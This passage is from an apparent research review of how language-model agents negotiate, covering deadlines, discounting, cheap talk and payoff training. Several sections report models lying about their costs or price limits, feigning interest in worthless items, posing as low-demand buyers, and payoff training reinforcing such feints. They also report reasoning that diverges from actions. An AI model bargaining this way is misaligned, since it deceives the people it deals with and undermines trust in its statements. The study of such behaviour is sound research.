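A countdown reminds an agent that there is a deadline, shows how much time is left, and may prompt the agent to hurry. Sehgal and colleagues ran further tests to separate these effects.

In one test, every turn included the line "Deadline approaching–act with urgency" instead of the number of seconds left. This produced more deals than the countdown did, although it didn't tell the agents how much time remained. GPT-5.1-chat-latest could therefore close deals without tracking the clock, as long as it was told to hurry. The line was often untrue, since it appeared even near the start. An agent that obeys it might concede too early, and comparing deal rates wouldn't reveal this.

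In May 2026, the researchers added two more tests with three models. In one, every turn began with a reminder of the total time, but not of the time left. In the other, the prompt told the agents to track the time themselves. They had to estimate how many words both sides had written, divide by 2.5 words per second, subtract the result from the total time, and choose a strategy accordingly. Deal rates had shifted since the original experiments, so each test had its own comparison groups.

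| Model | Test | Total time only | Reminder or self-tracking | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Reminder | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Reminder | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Reminder | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Self-tracking | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Self-tracking | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Self-tracking | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

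Forgetting the rule explains little of the failure, because repeating it every turn helped two of the models only slightly and the third not at all. Tracking the time left matters more. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when told to estimate the time left than when given an exact countdown, so it could estimate well enough but either didn't do so or didn't use the estimate unless told to. But the instruction also told it to adapt its strategy, which may have worked in the same way as the urgent message.

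GPT-5-mini gained nothing from tracking the time itself. One reason may be that the formula in its prompt counted only speaking time. GPT-5-mini wrote about 1,500 tokens of hidden reasoning per message, and in the original experiments its messages filled only about half of the available time, so its estimates would have left out much of the time that had passed. But self-tracking did even more harm when the researchers removed the speaking delay. GPT-5-mini reached a deal in 21%, 52% and 60% of talks at the three limits, compared with 95% to 98% without the instruction. The extra calculation may have used up the time, but the researchers did not identify the cause.

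### Talking the time away

The original experiment covered ten model configurations. The last two columns describe the talks without a countdown.

| Model | Deals, total time only | Deals, countdown | Messages per talk | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 5.8 | 106 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3% | 31.7% | 7.7 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 3.8 | 99 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 6.7 | 93 |
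| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.5 | 141 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 2.7 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% | 3.3 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0% | 1.3% | 3.2 | 142 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2.9 | 208 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0% | 3.0% | 1.9 | 49 |

The countdown raised the deal rate in nine of the ten configurations, but only five of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The configurations that almost never reached a deal exchanged fewer than four messages per talk. GPT-5.1 spent about 86 seconds speaking each message, and GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B spent much of their time thinking. These agents used up the time before the offers could improve, so they had little chance to respond to the deadline by accepting one.

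Sehgal and colleagues suggest that weak strategy was the main problem for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its long messages are another possible explanation, and testing it with a turn limit would help separate the two explanations. Negotiators can also respond to a deadline by writing less, but the models barely shortened their messages. With the countdown, GPT-4.1 cut its messages from 106 words to 98, and GPT-5.1-chat-latest cut its messages from 93 to 87.

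An agent can have a high deal rate and still handle the deadline badly. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B closed nearly a third of its talks. But its last offers were worth only about 9,100 points to the two sides together, and 6,500 with the countdown. The two sides could have had 9,000 between them by leaving without a deal. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how well people would do if they heard the time limit only once.

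### When delay shrinks the payoff

When payoffs shrink with each round, an agent has reason to settle quickly even without a deadline. In an early test, Deng and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model long since superseded, haggle over the price of one item. Both agents knew the seller's cost and the buyer's value. In Rubinstein's theory, the seller's share of the gain from trade depends only on how patient the two sides are, not on the size of the gain. The researchers held the cost at $1,000 and raised the buyer's value. Once that value reached $2,000, the seller's share stayed roughly constant, at about 78% when the prompts described both agents as busy and keen to close and about 63% when they described them as patient.

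This agreement gives the theory only limited support. The prompts contained no discount factors, so the researchers inferred factors of about 0.28 for the busy agents and 0.59 for the patient ones from the prices. When both sides are equally patient, Rubinstein's formula can fit any share between 50% and 100% for the first proposer. The results could have contradicted the theory only if that share had varied with the size of the gain, fallen below half, or moved in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction when the prompts changed.

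The supply-chain study *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gave both agents explicit discount factors, which allows a stricter test. A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The study covers 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The 98.9% agreement in an average of 2.98 rounds reported earlier comes from the 2,160 negotiations in which each model bargained with a copy of itself.

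In the equilibrium, a buyer who moves first reveals its demand through its offer, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. The models took longer at every level of patience. (A higher factor means more patience.)

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Average rounds | Surplus captured before discounting | Surplus left after discounting |
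|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 95.2% | 74.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 96.1% | 63.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 95.0% | 61.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 95.5% | 65.3% |

Delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the possible surplus. The models did respond to this loss. They settled sooner when one side was impatient, and when the researchers removed discounting, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. But they didn't speed up nearly enough. The ten-round limit rarely mattered, since only 24 of the 2,160 negotiations reached it without a deal.

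Stronger models were slower. Each company's flagship models averaged 3.25 rounds and captured 98.9% of the surplus before discounting, while the oldest and weakest models averaged 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. After discounting, both groups kept about 65%. In the clearest example, Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus but took so long that discounting left only 50.8%. Uninformative opening offers may cause part of the delay. Sellers who moved first proposed about 60 units on average, which was midway between what high-demand and low-demand buyers needed and suited neither.

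The announced patience also moved the division of the surplus in the direction that theory predicts, but by less than predicted. When the seller was much more patient, buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with a prediction of about 13%. When the buyer was much more patient, buyers got 71%, compared with a prediction of about 91%. These models therefore used the discount factors, but settled closer to an even split than theory predicts.

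A user can sometimes gain by giving an agent a discount factor different from the user's own. When the user's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers if the prompt gave a lower factor, which described them as less patient. GPT-4o-mini's average payoff rose by 278 when the prompt gave 0.7. The false figure may have offset the model's habit of bargaining for too long. No model gained on average from the same change as a seller.

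### Contracts that lose money

Some agents agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, despite instructions to refuse such deals. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% of those between mid-tier models, and none between flagships. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 36.2%. Deadline pressure is an unlikely cause, since the weakest models usually finished in about three of the ten available rounds.

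Miscalculation fits the evidence better. In 109 of the 138 cases that the study classified, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Suppose a buyer can sell each unit for $60 and expects demand of 40 units, give or take 10. If it orders 40 units and demand follows a bell-shaped distribution, it will sell only about 36 on average, because some units go unsold when demand is low and it can't sell more than 40 when demand is high. It can therefore expect to earn about $2,160. A buyer that simply multiplies 40 by $60 would expect $2,400, so it might agree to pay $2,300 and lose about $140 on average. In the other 29 cases, the seller accepted less than its production cost, a loss that is easier to check for.

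### Random endings

There is much less evidence on random endings. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included item division among ten games and pitted language models against a search program that chooses moves by simulating many continuations. The models performed about as well as the program. But the prompts contained no rule for how or when the game would end, so agents were told of no risk in repeatedly refusing offers. GPT-4 and a Mistral model struggled to reach agreements, while Llama-2-70b-chat and a CodeLlama model sometimes accepted lopsided divisions.

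The benchmark's score also doesn't show how often negotiations fail. Duan and colleagues subtract one side's total points from the other's and divide by the sum of the two totals. The score is zero whether both sides earn 300 points over 50 games or fail to agree in most games and earn 50 points each.

Lin and colleagues did state their random ending: the game had a 20% chance of ending in each round after round eight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, ahead of GPT-4o mini at 0.42 and GPT-4o at 0.35. A player that moved at random scored −0.47. These scores don't show much about how the models handled the risk, because the average match lasted eight turns and many probably ended before the risk began. The models also often misjudged the value of the proposals they accepted or refused. Even the most accurate model, GPT-4o mini, calculated the value of the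 other side's latest proposal correctly only 55% of the time.

In one match, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made GPT-4o mini an offer worth 14 of a possible 30 points. GPT-4o mini correctly noted that it was round eight and that the risk of the game ending was about to rise. But it wrongly valued the offer at 23 points and accepted on that basis.

Accepting may have been the right choice anyway. With a 20% risk of getting nothing, an agent should refuse 14 points only if it expects to get more than 17.5 by continuing. Claude's three previous offers had been worth 8, 11 and 14. Someone who saw only the acceptance might conclude that GPT-4o mini had weighed the risk well.

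None of these studies varied the breakdown probability while holding everything else fixed. The results on discounting don't replace that test, because a model might respond very differently to a certain loss and an equivalent gamble. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* raises the idea that a discount factor could represent the risk of breakdown. It doesn't test the idea, but suggests forced endings as one way to do so.

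### An experiment that would isolate the risk

An experimenter could test this directly by saving a negotiation when an offer is on the table and restarting it from there many times, changing only the probability of breakdown. The prompt would state that the agent will get 7 points if bargaining continues, so the agent wouldn't have to guess what the other side will do. The table shows the lowest offer, in whole points, that a rational agent should then accept.

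| Chance that a refusal ends the talks | If a breakdown pays 0 | If a breakdown pays 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 |
| 5% | 7 | 7 |
| 20% | 6 | 7 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 |

A model that simply reacts to the mention of a risk would accept lower offers in both columns, whereas one that weighs the risk properly would hold out for more when it would receive 4 from a breakdown. With about 400 answers at each setting, the experiment could reliably detect a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%.

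Variations on this test could show why the model fails. The experimenter could ask a separate copy what happens after a refusal, to check whether it can state the rule. To check whether the model tracks the risk, the experimenter could use a rising risk, like the one Cao and colleagues used, and give only the rule behind it, so that the model has to work out the current probability from the turn number. If its decisions improve when the prompt supplies that probability, it was failing to track the risk. A model that has the correct probability and still accepts the wrong offers is failing to act on it. Another version could replace a 20% risk with a certain 20% loss to see whether the model treats the two alike.

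Restarting from a saved position also avoids a selection bias. In ordinary games, a higher risk cuts more negotiations short, so those that reach round ten are fewer and possibly unusual. Researchers who compared only those negotiations could mistake a difference between them for a response to the risk.

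## Whether agents reveal, withhold or misstate what they value

Every offer and refusal gives the other side some evidence about an agent's values. When the rules allow free text, an agent can also state its values, withhold them or misstate them. Such messages are called cheap talk because they don't directly affect payoffs, they bind nobody, and the other side can't check them.

### What honesty gains and what it costs

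In the running example, A values a book, a hat and the ball at 1, 3 and 1 points, and B values them at 2, 1 and 2. If both reveal these values, they can see that giving A the hats and B everything else would move them from a 5–5 deal to the 6–8 deal. They can also work this out without numbers if A says it values hats most and B says it values them least.

But suppose B gives its exact values first, and A falsely replies that its own are the same. B now believes they are competing for the same things. A offers to give up all three books in return for both hats and the ball. By A's claimed values, A would get 4 points and B 6, so A seems to be making a sacrifice. By its real values, A gets 7. Compared with the honest deal, A gains 1 point and B loses 2.

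This bluff barely shows in the outcome scores. The 7–6 deal is Pareto efficient, and its joint value of 13 is 93% of the maximum. A could also have reached the same deal without lying. Once B had disclosed its values, A could work out that the books alone were worth 6 points to B and ask for the ball as well.

B has less to gain from bluffing in this pool. Only two splits give it more than 8 points, and they leave A with one hat or nothing. Bluffing can also backfire when both sides do it. If A claims to value books highly, B claims to value hats highly, and each believes the other, A ends up with the books and the ball and B with the hats. They score 4 and 2, both worse than 5 points each.

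*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measured how much language-model agents lose by disclosing private information. It had agents bargain against a fixed program, then added one sentence to the agent's side that disclosed such information. Where the agent had originally disclosed nothing and both versions ended in a deal, the added sentence reduced the agent's normalized surplus by 0.30 to 0.32. The size of that loss depends on how the program exploits the disclosure, and a language model in its place might exploit it less.

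### What theory says about cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey. In their model, a sender knows a number and sends a message about it, and a receiver then chooses an action. The sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose if it knew the number. If the receiver believed every message, the sender would exaggerate, so exact claims can't be credible, though vague ones sometimes can.

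In the standard example, the number $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants an action equal to $\theta$, the sender wants $\theta + b$, and each loses the square of the action's distance from its ideal. With $b = 0.1$, the most informative equilibrium has two messages. The sender says "low" when $\theta$ is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so no sender gains by switching messages. When $b$ is 0.25 or more, messages carry no information. For any $b$, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender.

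The result assumes that only the sender has private information, only the receiver acts, the receiver can't commit to a response in advance, and both know the size of the bias and how likely each number is. In the item game, both agents have private information, both act, and they can discuss several values. Because the whole pool is worth 10 points to each agent, an agent that claims a higher value for books must claim a lower one for hats or the ball. This could make a ranking more believable than a claim to want everything, but A's bluff shows that a false ranking can still benefit the agent that gives it. The theory suggests that, in general, agents can credibly communicate less as their interests diverge, but it gives no exact prediction for this game.

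In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite asked whether better rules could solve the problem for a buyer and a seller bargaining over one object. Each side knows only its own value, the two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no set of rules can guarantee a trade in every worthwhile case if both sides are free to refuse and no outsider adds money. The buyer gains by understating its value and the seller by overstating its own, and rewarding both for honesty would cost more than the trades bring in. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible rules produce a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's, and they capture about 84% of the possible gains.

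The theorem doesn't carry over directly to agents dividing a pool of items without money, but a referee would face a similar problem. Suppose the referee asks both agents for their values and gives each item to whoever claims to value it more. Honest answers lead to 6–8. If A instead reports 0 for a book, 2 for a hat and 6 for the ball, its reported values still add up to 10, but the referee gives it both hats and the ball, and the result is again 7–6.

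### Knowing the other side's limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether language models misstate their private information without being told to. Buyers and sellers haggled over ten cheap goods, such as rice, salt and bananas. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The prompts gave each agent its own price limit and a short persona, such as a budget-conscious shopper, and did not mention deception.

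The researchers varied whether both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither knew the other side's limit. An agent that didn't know the limit was given only a range containing it. Two Claude models, two GPT models and the small Qwen3.5-9B each played 80 games against itself in every condition. GPT-5.2 rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4. A lie about the agent's own limit scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim scored 1, and keeping quiet scored 2. Agents earned the top scores by being open about their limit or by helping the other side at their own expense.

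When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed side's honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models. Yet the uninformed side got the better price with every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, took 70% of the surplus as an uninformed buyer and 68% as an uninformed seller.

In theory, the advantage should go the other way. Suppose a seller of rice will accept as little as $1.65 and knows that the buyer will pay up to $2.55. The seller can hold out for $2.50, which the buyer should accept if the alternative is no deal. At the very least, the seller could ignore what it knows and bargain as it did when neither side was informed, which brought sellers roughly half the surplus. The buyer's prompt didn't reveal that the seller knew its limit, so the buyer had little reason to respond differently.

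Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side made concessions when the other side opened with an extreme price. They suggest that the informed side's misleading claims were not credible enough to move the price, while an opening price contains no claim to doubt.

The same pattern would appear if each agent simply opened at the best price for itself that the other might accept, and the two then met halfway. The seller's limit for rice lies between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00. The table applies this haggling habit to a seller's limit of $1.65 and a buyer's limit of $2.55, and compares the result with what the models did.

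| Who knows the other's limit | Seller opens at | Buyer opens at | Buyer's share if they meet halfway | Buyer's average share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2.55 | $1.65 | 50% | 50–56% |
| Neither | $3.00 | $1.20 | 50% | 40–53% |
| Only the seller | $2.55 | $1.20 | 75% | 58–70% |
| Only the buyer | $3.00 | $1.65 | 25% | 32–37% |

An informed seller doesn't ask for more than the buyer can pay, so it opens lower than an uninformed one would. It then concedes as usual, so its knowledge leaves it worse off. This explanation fits the strong influence of opening prices that Cosentino and colleagues found, but the experiment did not test it directly.

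Knowing the other side's value helps an agent that can make the final offer. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a price game with one offer and one reply. In the baseline, both sides were told only that a profitable price existed. Compared with this baseline, telling the seller the buyer's exact value increased the seller's gain with all ten models when the seller made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, the same information left the seller's gain unchanged or reduced it with nine of the ten. The uninformed side therefore doesn't always have the advantage when language models bargain.

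The high agreement rates in *Used Car Salesbots?*, between 97.5% and 100%, don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite either. Every buyer's limit was above every seller's, so a fixed price of $2.10 for rice would have suited them all. Because they negotiated only over price, knowing the other side's limit could change how the gains were split but not their total, while in the item game it can change both.

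### Feigned interest and exact values

*Emergent Deception from Semi-Cooperative Negotiations*, a small study by Elias, Liu and Wang for an October 2023 hackathon, provides the most direct evidence of feigned interest in the item game. GPT-4 agents divided pools of items like those Lewis and colleagues used. Some agents feigned interest in items that were worth nothing to them, although their prompts hadn't suggested it. The study gives examples but doesn't report how often this happened.

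Elias and colleagues also told some agents that they could misrepresent their values. These agents averaged a normalized reward of 0.71 when they moved first and 0.48 when they moved second, compared with 0.65 and 0.45 for agents that weren't told this. Their opponents' rewards fell by 0.01. The write-up gives neither the number of games nor a margin of error, and differences this small could be due to chance.

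In another test, one agent knew the other's values and averaged 0.71, while the other averaged 0.36. When neither agent had this information, first movers averaged 0.65 and second movers 0.45. The write-up doesn't make clear whether the informed agent moved first or second, so the benefit of knowing could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.26.

Erdogan and colleagues provide much stronger evidence on what happens when agents know what the other side values. Two agents each held a stock of two goods and could swap units. The researchers told each agent either how the other ranked the goods or exactly how much the other valued each unit. Each model played 90 markets per condition against a copy of itself. For four of the ten models, the table shows the share of the maximum joint gain achieved.

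| Model | Rankings known | Exact values known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The first two models could already find good trades from rankings alone. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised its own gain while lowering the total, as A's demand for the ball does in the example. In markets where the second agent had the most to gain from such counteroffers, their number rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent gained 11 percentage points of the maximum total and the first lost more than 22, about the same ratio as in the example.

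Exact values helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, which had been missing good trades. With ten goods instead of two, and so more trades to search through, knowing exact values increased the joint gain for nine of the ten models. In a pool as small as the example's, an agent may therefore do better to disclose its ranking but not its exact values. However, the agents in this experiment could trust the information because the researchers supplied it, whereas a ranking sent by the other side may be false.

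### Silence when sharing would pay

Agents also withhold information when sharing it would help them. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents buy from a shared stock of resources to complete private projects. A project might need three units of wood and two of stone and be worth 50 points. The agents exchanged up to five messages each and then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, both got nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games of four rounds in every pairing.

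Talking raised joint scores even when the agents' interests conflicted. In the most competitive games, pairs that could talk achieved 63% of the best joint score, compared with 18% for pairs that couldn't. In games where both agents could get their own best result, the figures were 87% and 57%. Yet agents volunteered information about their projects in only 56% of rounds. Some caution was reasonable at first, because it wasn't yet clear whether their goals conflicted.

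In 12.5% of rounds, pairs ordered equal amounts instead of finding out what each other needed, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best joint result. A and B would make the same mistake if they settled on 5–5 without asking about hats. When an agent proposed what the other should take, it typically did so in its first message, before either side had learned anything.

To see how much the missing information mattered, Yao and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash each other's projects before they talked. The average joint score rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, and wasteful equal splits fell from 5.0% of rounds to 1.7%. But pairs reached the best possible result no more often, in 50.0% of rounds compared with 52.9% without the information. When they had a poor plan that they could have improved, they repeated it 47% of the time, up from 23%.

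Some pairs agreed on a plan and then placed orders that broke it. A judge model found abandoned agreements in 42% of the rounds in which the agents ordered too much. An agent that agrees to buy six units of stone and then orders eight has misled its partner, but it may have lost track of the agreement. The item game prevents this failure when accepting a proposal binds both sides.

### Whether withholding is dishonest

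Researchers disagree about how to classify silence. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give it the neutral score of 2. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, count a plain refusal to explain as honest. Their agents had to assign staff to projects without revealing why an employee wanted to avoid a colleague. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, define manipulation more broadly, to include withholding information in a way that undermines an informed decision.

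There is a good case that an agent in the item game can fairly stay silent about its values. Each agent knows from the rules that the other has private values, and neither has promised to reveal them. Revealing them can get an agent a worse deal, and an agent bargaining for someone else may have a duty to keep them confidential.

One argument against treating silence as more acceptable than bluffing is that it can harm the other side just as much. If A says nothing about its values and proposes to keep both hats and the ball, B ends up with 6 points, the same as after a bluff. A can also withhold information selectively. It might truthfully say that it is giving up all three books but leave out that they are worth little to it. This is similar to offering a true but secondary reason as if it were the real one, which Taraz and colleagues classify as misdirection and therefore as deception.

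The more useful distinction is based on what the agent leads the other side to believe. If agent A declines to state its values, agent B remains uncertain and can ask again or test A with a different offer. But if A pretends to give up something it values, B thinks it already knows A's values and has less reason to check. A study that combines the two in one "deception rate" can't show which one its agents did.

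### What would make a misstatement strategic

A false statement may be part of a plan, a habit of speech, a mistake or an effect of the prompt. These explanations predict different behavior in the item game.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Planned misstatement | A can state its true values privately, feigns interest in whatever B wants, trades the false concession for something better, and stops when bluffing no longer pays |
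| Haggling style | A makes much the same claims whatever B wants |
| Error | A also gives the wrong values in a private answer |
| Following the prompt | The claims disappear when the prompt drops its bargaining advice or persona |

An experimenter could test whether A feigned interest in the books as part of a plan by changing B's values so that B cares mostly about the ball. If A was planning, it should now feign interest in the ball. None of the item studies described here included this test, so the GPT-4 examples don't show whether the model was planning or imitating how people haggle.

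Zaman and colleagues did test whether misstatement responds to incentives. Two copies of a model discussed how to share 100 tokens, and each then stated how much it valued them. The rules divided the tokens in proportion to the stated values:

$$\text{tokens}_i = 100 \times \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

Two agents that both state 50 get 50 tokens each. If one states 150 instead, it gets 75. The researchers subtracted a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 from the payoff of an agent that misstated its value, and counted any overstatement of more than 10% as a lie. The penalty of 250 was always larger than the most an agent could gain by lying.

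Across 5,400 games with six models, the size of the penalty affected lying more than twice as strongly as the instructions did, even though the instructions ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The five reasoning models lied less as the penalty rose. The sixth, a Llama model without reasoning training, barely reacted, so a calculation of payoffs can't explain most of its lying. The reasoning models' response is good evidence that their lies were partly strategic, in the limited sense of depending on the payoff. But a model can also infer from a penalty that the experimenter disapproves of lying. Adding a version in which honest statements carry the penalty would help separate the effect of the payoff from the effect of this disapproval.

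In the supply-contract negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers with high demand could get better terms by posing as buyers with low demand. They did so in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers, who had no such incentive, posed as high-demand buyers in 1.3% of theirs. Theory predicts more imitation when buyers are impatient, but the average rate fell from 17.8% when both sides were patient to 9.2% when the buyer was impatient.

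An agent's private reasoning can help rule out an honest mistake. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' price negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and received an offer of 25. It noted privately that this would give it a profit of 2.6 and concluded that it should push for more, but it told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, GPT-5.1, then reasoned that the cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller could not bargain further, but it rejected that offer too, again claiming that it was below cost, and gave up a profit of 3.6.

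The seller seems to have planned its first false claim, since it knew the truth and wanted a higher price. Its final refusal looks like an error, perhaps because it had begun to act as if the claim were true. Erdogan and colleagues say, however, that the example doesn't establish an intent to deceive.

Written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to what a model will do. In 13 other negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money, and in 11 of them it recommended rejecting the offer in its explanation. In a staffing task run by Taraz and colleagues, agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that there was evidence against a claim, then concluded that the claim wasn't really false. It is hard to tell whether such an agent is lying or has reasoned its way to a convenient belief.

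### What judge models can and can't detect

Most figures for dishonesty come from another language model that reads the transcript, and they vary greatly depending on what that model counts as dishonest. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a classifier found that buyers misrepresented their demand in 4.0% of turns when it was high and 1.4% when it was low. They told the truth about it in roughly half of their turns and withheld it in about 47%. The same study flagged 56.5% of all turns because an agent appealed to fairness while its private reasoning was purely self-interested. An agent that aims to maximize its own profit will reason about profit, so this label may catch ordinary politeness. The researchers call these labels exploratory.

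In the business-school scenarios of Zhu and colleagues, a judge estimated lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and single digits or low double digits for xAI's models. These figures may reflect differences between models in the same scenarios, but they are not directly comparable with the 1.4% to 4.0% above.

Even a judge with access to the truth has to interpret bargaining language. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30. The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty. Taken literally, the statement was a lie, but many shoppers would hear it as a conventional way of making an offer. In its private note for that round, the seller mentioned only signaling that a deal was close.

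An average score of 1 in that study could mean that every agent made misleading claims, or that half lied outright and half kept quiet. Miceli-Barone and colleagues say that outright lies were rare, which favors the first reading. GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the five models it rated, so a second judge from another company would be a useful check.

Yao and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 40 rounds. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.4 or higher for every label except one, where it was 0.30. Agreement at this level can support broad comparisons, but the judge will often be wrong about individual messages.

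Researchers could avoid some of this in the item game, because the experimenter knows every agent's true values. Each agent could state its values in a fixed format alongside its messages, and a few lines of code could compare them with the true ones, much as Zaman and colleagues did with a single number. Code would still miss a feigned concession that never mentions a value, such as A's reluctant offer to give up the books, so people would need to read at least a sample of the transcripts.

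## What training on payoff does to deals and honesty

Most of the agents described so far are general-purpose models, but developers can also train an agent on the negotiation game itself. The agent plays many games, a program scores each result, and a training algorithm makes the moves from high-scoring games more likely. The score usually depends only on the deal, so if a false statement helps the agent get a good deal, training reinforces it along with everything else the agent wrote in that game.

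### How the reward ranks deals

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, use a formula that covers the main choices of reward. Agent A receives

$$R_A = u_A + \lambda u_B.$$

The reward is A's own points when $\lambda = 0$, the joint value when $\lambda = 1$, and A's lead over B when $\lambda = -1$. The table shows all three rewards for the running example.

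| Result (A–B) | Own points | Joint value | Lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 6–8 | 6 | 14 | −2 |
| 7–6 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| 8–4 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 10–0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent trained on its own points should push past 6–8 towards 10–0, as far as B will accept. One trained on joint value should aim for 6–8, but has no reason to prefer 5–5 to a deal that gives one side everything. An agent trained on its lead over B would choose no deal over 6–8.

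Training algorithms typically compare each game's result with an average. Suppose A plays the example four times and ends with 6–8, 7–6, 8–4 and no deal. If the reward is A's own points, the average is 5.25. The 8–4 game is 2.75 above that, so the algorithm reinforces A's moves in that game most strongly. If the reward is joint value, the average is 9.75, and the 6–8 game is furthest above it, by 4.25. With either reward, the failed game is much further from the average than the others. An agent that often fails to agree will therefore learn to make deals first and to make better ones later.

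### Training on the agent's own points

Lewis and colleagues trained a copy of their imitation network by having it negotiate against the original and rewarding it for its own score. They kept the original fixed because the language drifted away from human English when both networks learned. For the same reason, they made one update on the human dialogues after every four on payoff. They also built agents that, before each turn, drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of each, and sent the message with the best average result.

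The table gives average scores out of 10, counting failed talks as zero.

| Agent | Against the practice partner (agent–partner) | Against people (agent–person) | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4–5.5 | 4.7–5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained on payoff | 7.1–4.2 | 4.3–5.0 | 67.3% |
| Looking ahead | 7.3–5.1 | 5.2–5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3–4.2 | 4.6–4.2 | 57.2% |

Training on payoff raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against its practice partner, an imitation network, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in new words. This worked better on the network than on people, who often walked away.

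These agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them and then give them up as a concession. In one game, the pool held four books, two hats and a ball, and only the hats were worth anything to the agent. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The agent scored 10 and the person 6, the highest combined score possible. But if the person had known that the books were worthless to the agent, they could have held out for one of the hats, which would have given the agent 5 and the person 8.

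Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases like this but did not report a rate. The agent in the example had been trained on payoff and also looked ahead, and either could have produced the feint. The people in the data were generally honest, so a model that only imitates them is unlikely to produce a deceptive message, but a search for high scores can still select one.

Liao and colleagues' results suggest the opposite about honesty. They had two copies of GPT-3.5 play 500 games, trained the model to imitate the dialogues with above-average rewards, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. When only a player's own points counted, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 when the copies played each other and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. GPT-4 scored 4.3 against itself without this training.

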